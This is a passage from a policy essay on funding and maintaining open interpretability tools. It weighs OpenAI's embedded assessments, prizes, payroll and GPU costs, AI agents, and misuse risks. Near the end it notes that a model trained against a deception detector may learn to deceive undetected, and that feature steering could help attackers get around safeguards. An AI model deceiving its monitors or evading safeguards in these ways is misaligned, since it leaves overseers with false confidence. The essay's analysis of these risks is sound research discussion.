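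Interpretability in general therefore does not seem to lack money, but most of this funding pays for research, commercial products or assessments of particular models. The maintainers of widely used tools, such as TransformerLens and Neuronpedia, have had far less.

### Inside OpenAI, on OpenAI's terms

Outsiders are also gaining some access to private models. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four independent organizations, including Goodfire and Transluce, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company.

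Goodfire's researchers will use their platform to study the internal computations of OpenAI's models and to monitor and debug training. NDIF cannot offer this kind of access. But *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the main audience is its own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

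Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. It can read the models' raw written reasoning, but the announced plan does not include studying their activations. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it sets out the conditions:

- OpenAI pays for the computing but does not pay Transluce.
- OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information from the report.
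- Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Transluce can tell the public what access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed.

The last condition makes the others easier to accept, because readers will at least know where the gaps are. The restriction on internal models is the most serious, since a company's newest models may be the ones outsiders most need to know about.

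A new organization would probably get no better terms of access to companies' models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that even the UK institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. A new organization could, however, give every assessor the same well-tested tools. If Goodfire examines one company's models with its own platform and another group examines a rival's with different software, the results are hard to compare.

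### Who has asked for what

The Federation of American Scientists published an early blueprint for FROs, so it would be a natural advocate for one in interpretability. Yet Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo by one of its policy fellows, doesn't ask for one. It recommends that the US government:

1. make interpretability a strategic priority for research funding, and support it with grants, prizes, tax credits and promises to buy successful tools
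2. sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups to find and fix security flaws in models
3. prefer more interpretable AI systems when it buys them, for example by counting a poor understanding of a system as part of its cost

The buying preference could have the largest effect, because it would give companies a commercial reason to make their models easier to inspect. But it needs a way to rank models by interpretability, which the memo says is currently difficult. A crude ranking might reward the company that publishes the most papers. Promises to buy tools would suit a business like Goodfire better than a non-profit that gives its tools away.

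In their March 2025 submission to the government, Bau and his colleagues asked for long-term funding, reserved computing and technical standards. Their plan also works through existing institutions, and they suggest several possible sources of money, including NSF, DARPA and the Energy Department. They base their case for spending more on a comparison with AOL, once the dominant American internet provider. They argue that AOL lost because it tried to control access to the internet, while companies like Google won by making the web understandable. They expect AI companies that keep their models closed to lose in the same way.

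Google could index the web because most pages were public, but nobody can build a business on the internals of a model whose owner keeps them secret. This weakens the comparison, and the argument supports the proposed access standard much more than it supports a new organization.

The closest thing to a route for creating an interpretability FRO was a call for ideas that Convergent ran with the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder of ambitious research. Ideas had to relate to ARIA's areas of interest, which include mathematics for safe AI. Marblestone and Gamick report that nearly 100 teams applied and five joined a six-month residency to develop their ideas. They describe two of the concepts, a system for sharing environmental data and a type of hardware that could help govern AI. Such hardware might, for example, let a regulator check what a company uses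 its chips for, but it would not explain what a model computes.

As of fall 2025, the fields they named for existing FROs ranged from immunology to ocean carbon removal but did not include interpretability. They listed controlling AI systems among the urgent problems Convergent was looking into, and expected the ARIA call to produce at least one new FRO.

The White House's AI Action Plan recommended long-term agreements with FROs, but it put DARPA in charge of the interpretability program that became AI Forge.

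All this could mean that interpretability researchers don't want an FRO, or that they haven't had a reason to propose one. Marblestone and Gamick found that scientists rarely have a reason to sketch out an FRO unless somebody credible is offering to fund one. A funder could find out which explanation is right fairly cheaply by inviting short proposals for interpretability tools and paying the best two or three teams to plan in detail.

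### A million-dollar prize instead

A prize doesn't require a new organization. Martian's $1 million prize, about the cost of three people for a year, is for progress on what the company sees as the field's four main problems. It thinks current explanations often fail to generalize, have little practical use, cover only small parts of a model, and take too much work to apply to the largest models.

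Martian focuses on models that write code. Researchers can run a program and inspect each step, so it is easier to tell whether an explanation of the model's behavior is right. Martian also wants benchmarks that check whether fixing one behavior breaks another. This demand is sensible, and a public program could adopt it.

Unlike the funder of an FRO, the funder of an ordinary prize pays only for results and doesn't have to guess which team or method will succeed. But entrants have to pay for the work first, so a prize favors people who already have a salary and GPUs. Martian partly avoids this by offering grants as well.

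The larger problem is that Martian will judge papers by how much progress they could make, while the work of fixing bugs and supporting new models comes afterwards. A regular grant would fund that work better than an annual prize for the most useful library, because a maintainer can't count on winning a prize to pay rent.

### A $30 million payroll

Suppose that an interpretability FRO has 20 staff for five years, at a full cost of $300,000 a year each. This covers salaries, taxes, benefits and office space:

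20 × $300,000 × 5 = $30 million

Computing would be an additional cost. When Goodfire collected activations from a trillion-parameter model, it planned for ten machines with eight GPUs each. Running 80 GPUs continuously for five years takes about 3.5 million GPU-hours. Rental prices vary a lot with the chip and the contract, but the total would be $10.5 million at $3 per GPU-hour and $21 million at $6.

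| Full cost per person per year | Staff only | With 80 GPUs at $3 an hour | With 80 GPUs at $6 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $30 million | $40.5 million | $51 million |
| $500,000 | $50 million | $60.5 million | $71 million |
| $1 million | $100 million | $110.5 million | $121 million |

Convergent looked for projects that cost $20–50 million, so the budget is quite sensitive to pay. At $500,000 per person, staff pay alone would use all of it.

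The FRO might not need 80 GPUs all the time. Goodfire's job would take six hours on 80 GPUs, or 480 GPU-hours, and would cost $1,440 at the lower price of $3 per GPU-hour. Running a single eight-GPU machine for five years would cost about $1 million. The large costs come from keeping big models available for other people to use, so an FRO that builds software and leaves the hosting to a national computing program could spend nearly all its money on staff.

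Even $30 million is a lot for this field. The entire Alignment Project has about $36 million at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's grant. The same $30 million could also pay 100 maintainers of existing tools $60,000 a year for five years, the rate Bryce Meyer requested for maintaining TransformerLens. Professional engineers would usually cost more, but the comparison suggests that a funder should support existing maintainers properly before paying for a new team, unless the work needs many people in one place. Merging several overlapping libraries and testing the result on every major open-weight model might be such a job.

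### Would companies release the tools anyway?

AI companies already release many interpretability resources, from feature dictionaries to software for tracing circuits. Their own demand for better methods is also growing. The Information reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while staff were struggling to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. A company in that position will pay for better methods even without public funding.

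This makes it unwise to found an FRO mainly to invent methods or train dictionaries. It's a weaker argument against founding one to maintain tools, because a company can publish a method and then move its engineers to something else. A start-up's plans can also change suddenly. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, it could have kept the platform for itself.

Goodfire, a company worth over $1 billion, also depends on public goods built by others. In September 2026 Ai2, a non-profit research institute, described how Goodfire had used the institute's fully open system for the later stages of training. With it, Goodfire predicted changes in a model's behavior, traced unwanted behavior to individual training examples and tested ways to fix it. Outsiders could not have done this with a model whose developer released only the parameters, because they would have had no training examples to search.

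Neither company releases nor an FRO would settle whether findings apply to private models. Goodfire recently argued that ordinary neurons are easier to interpret than most researchers had assumed, which could make some dictionaries unnecessary. The blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises this work but regrets that outsiders can't know whether the techniques work on companies' secret model designs, though they think at least some probably do. A new organization could make the test easy to run, but the companies would still have to run it or let outsiders run it.

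### Hiring people who could work at an AI company

The companies can offer shares as well as higher salaries, while a non-profit has no shares to give. An employee's 0.1% stake in Goodfire would have been worth $1.25 million on paper at the company's valuation, and about $5 million at the price OpenAI considered. Convergent's FROs already find some of the best-paid positions hard to fill.

Other employers have managed, however. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. Transluce says it regularly competes with leading AI companies for staff and wins. It wrote this in an appeal to donors, so it had a reason to sound confident, but its team does include former Google DeepMind researchers.

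Staff at both organizations examine important models, sometimes before the public sees them, and can influence what a company does next. An FRO might not be able to offer that. Maintaining a library is less exciting, so an FRO would probably have to recruit people who enjoy building reliable software, most of whom wouldn't need to be interpretability researchers. If five senior specialists cost $1 million each per year and the other 15 staff cost $300,000 each, the payroll would be $47.5 million over five years. That is within Convergent's range if somebody else pays for most of the computing.

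Interpretability has so few researchers that an FRO recruiting five well-known specialists from universities and non-profits mostly moves them from one useful job to another. It adds more if it trains good engineers from outside the field.

### When AI agents write the tools

The most serious objection to a large team is that AI agents may let a few engineers do the same work. Goodfire was already using agents for interpretability research in July 2025, and new tools have since come to take very little effort to write. If five engineers with agents could do the work of 20, the payroll would fall from $30 million to $7.5 million. At that cost, the project would be closer to a large grant than to an FRO.

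Agents may also take over the use of the tools. Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, outlines a system for experts who know nothing about a model's internals. In one of his examples, a doctor sees that a medical AI has wrongly assumed that a patient lacks iron. The doctor explains the mistake, and an agent then:

1. turns the complaint into a hypothesis about what happened inside the model
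2. uses interpretability tools to find the features or circuits responsible
3. tries several ways of editing the model and predicts their side effects
4. applies the best one and checks that it worked

Barez presents this as a research agenda, so it isn't evidence that agents can do all of it yet. If they can, there will be less need for the attractive websites and simple interfaces that human users rely on, and more need for tools that give correct answers, because an agent could run thousands of experiments on faulty software before anyone notices.

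The Lean FRO's AI-written kernel came with a proof of its consistency. Interpretability software usually has no such proof, so it is harder to check. Code that changes the wrong layer of a model may run without an error and produce a plausible graph. Someone has to compare the results with networks whose workings are known, repeat the comparison after every update, and decide which of the many easily written new tools are worth maintaining.

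That is real work, but it doesn't obviously take 20 people. Anyone proposing an FRO in 2026 should explain why a team of five with a generous budget for AI agents and computing could not do it.

### Could open tools speed up AI itself?

Better tools for understanding models can also help people build stronger ones. Goodfire says it used interpretability in training to halve a language model's hallucinations. Alibaba's Qwen team has used features to improve its models. Ho expects interpretability to reveal new ways to make training more efficient.

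The Federation of American Scientists' memo argues that interpretability would let the government use AI in more high-stakes settings, and Bau and colleagues call it the key to American dominance in AI. If they are right, public money for open interpretability tools would speed up the development and use of AI, including by America's rivals. Some advocates treat faster development and use as a benefit, but people who want more time to make AI safe should count it as a drawback.

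It is unclear how large this drawback is. The leading companies have their own tools and would gain relatively little from a better public library of tools, while smaller developers might gain more. Many improvements are also hard to classify as either safety or commercial gains, since a model that invents fewer facts is both safer and easier to sell.

Using these tools in training carries a separate danger, and anyone can do it if the tools are open. If a developer penalizes a model whenever a detector finds signs of deception, the model may learn to deceive in ways the detector misses. The developer would then have a less reliable detector and too much confidence in the model.

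People could also misuse the tools deliberately. Goodfire has worked with the company Haize Labs on changing a model's features to find its weaknesses, and an attacker could use the same technique to get around a model's safeguards. Goodfire says it has a responsibility to prevent misuse of its technology, and it can refuse a suspicious customer. An FRO can't take back a library after publishing it.

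These risks differ greatly between tools. A testbed of models with planted behaviors mostly helps auditors and does little for someone who wants to train a more capable model. Software that feeds a model's features directly into its training is much more useful to developers. A funder could pay for the testbed, ask for a review before releasing the training software, and continue to support ordinary libraries for reading activations. Hundreds of projects use those libraries, so maintaining them would add little risk.
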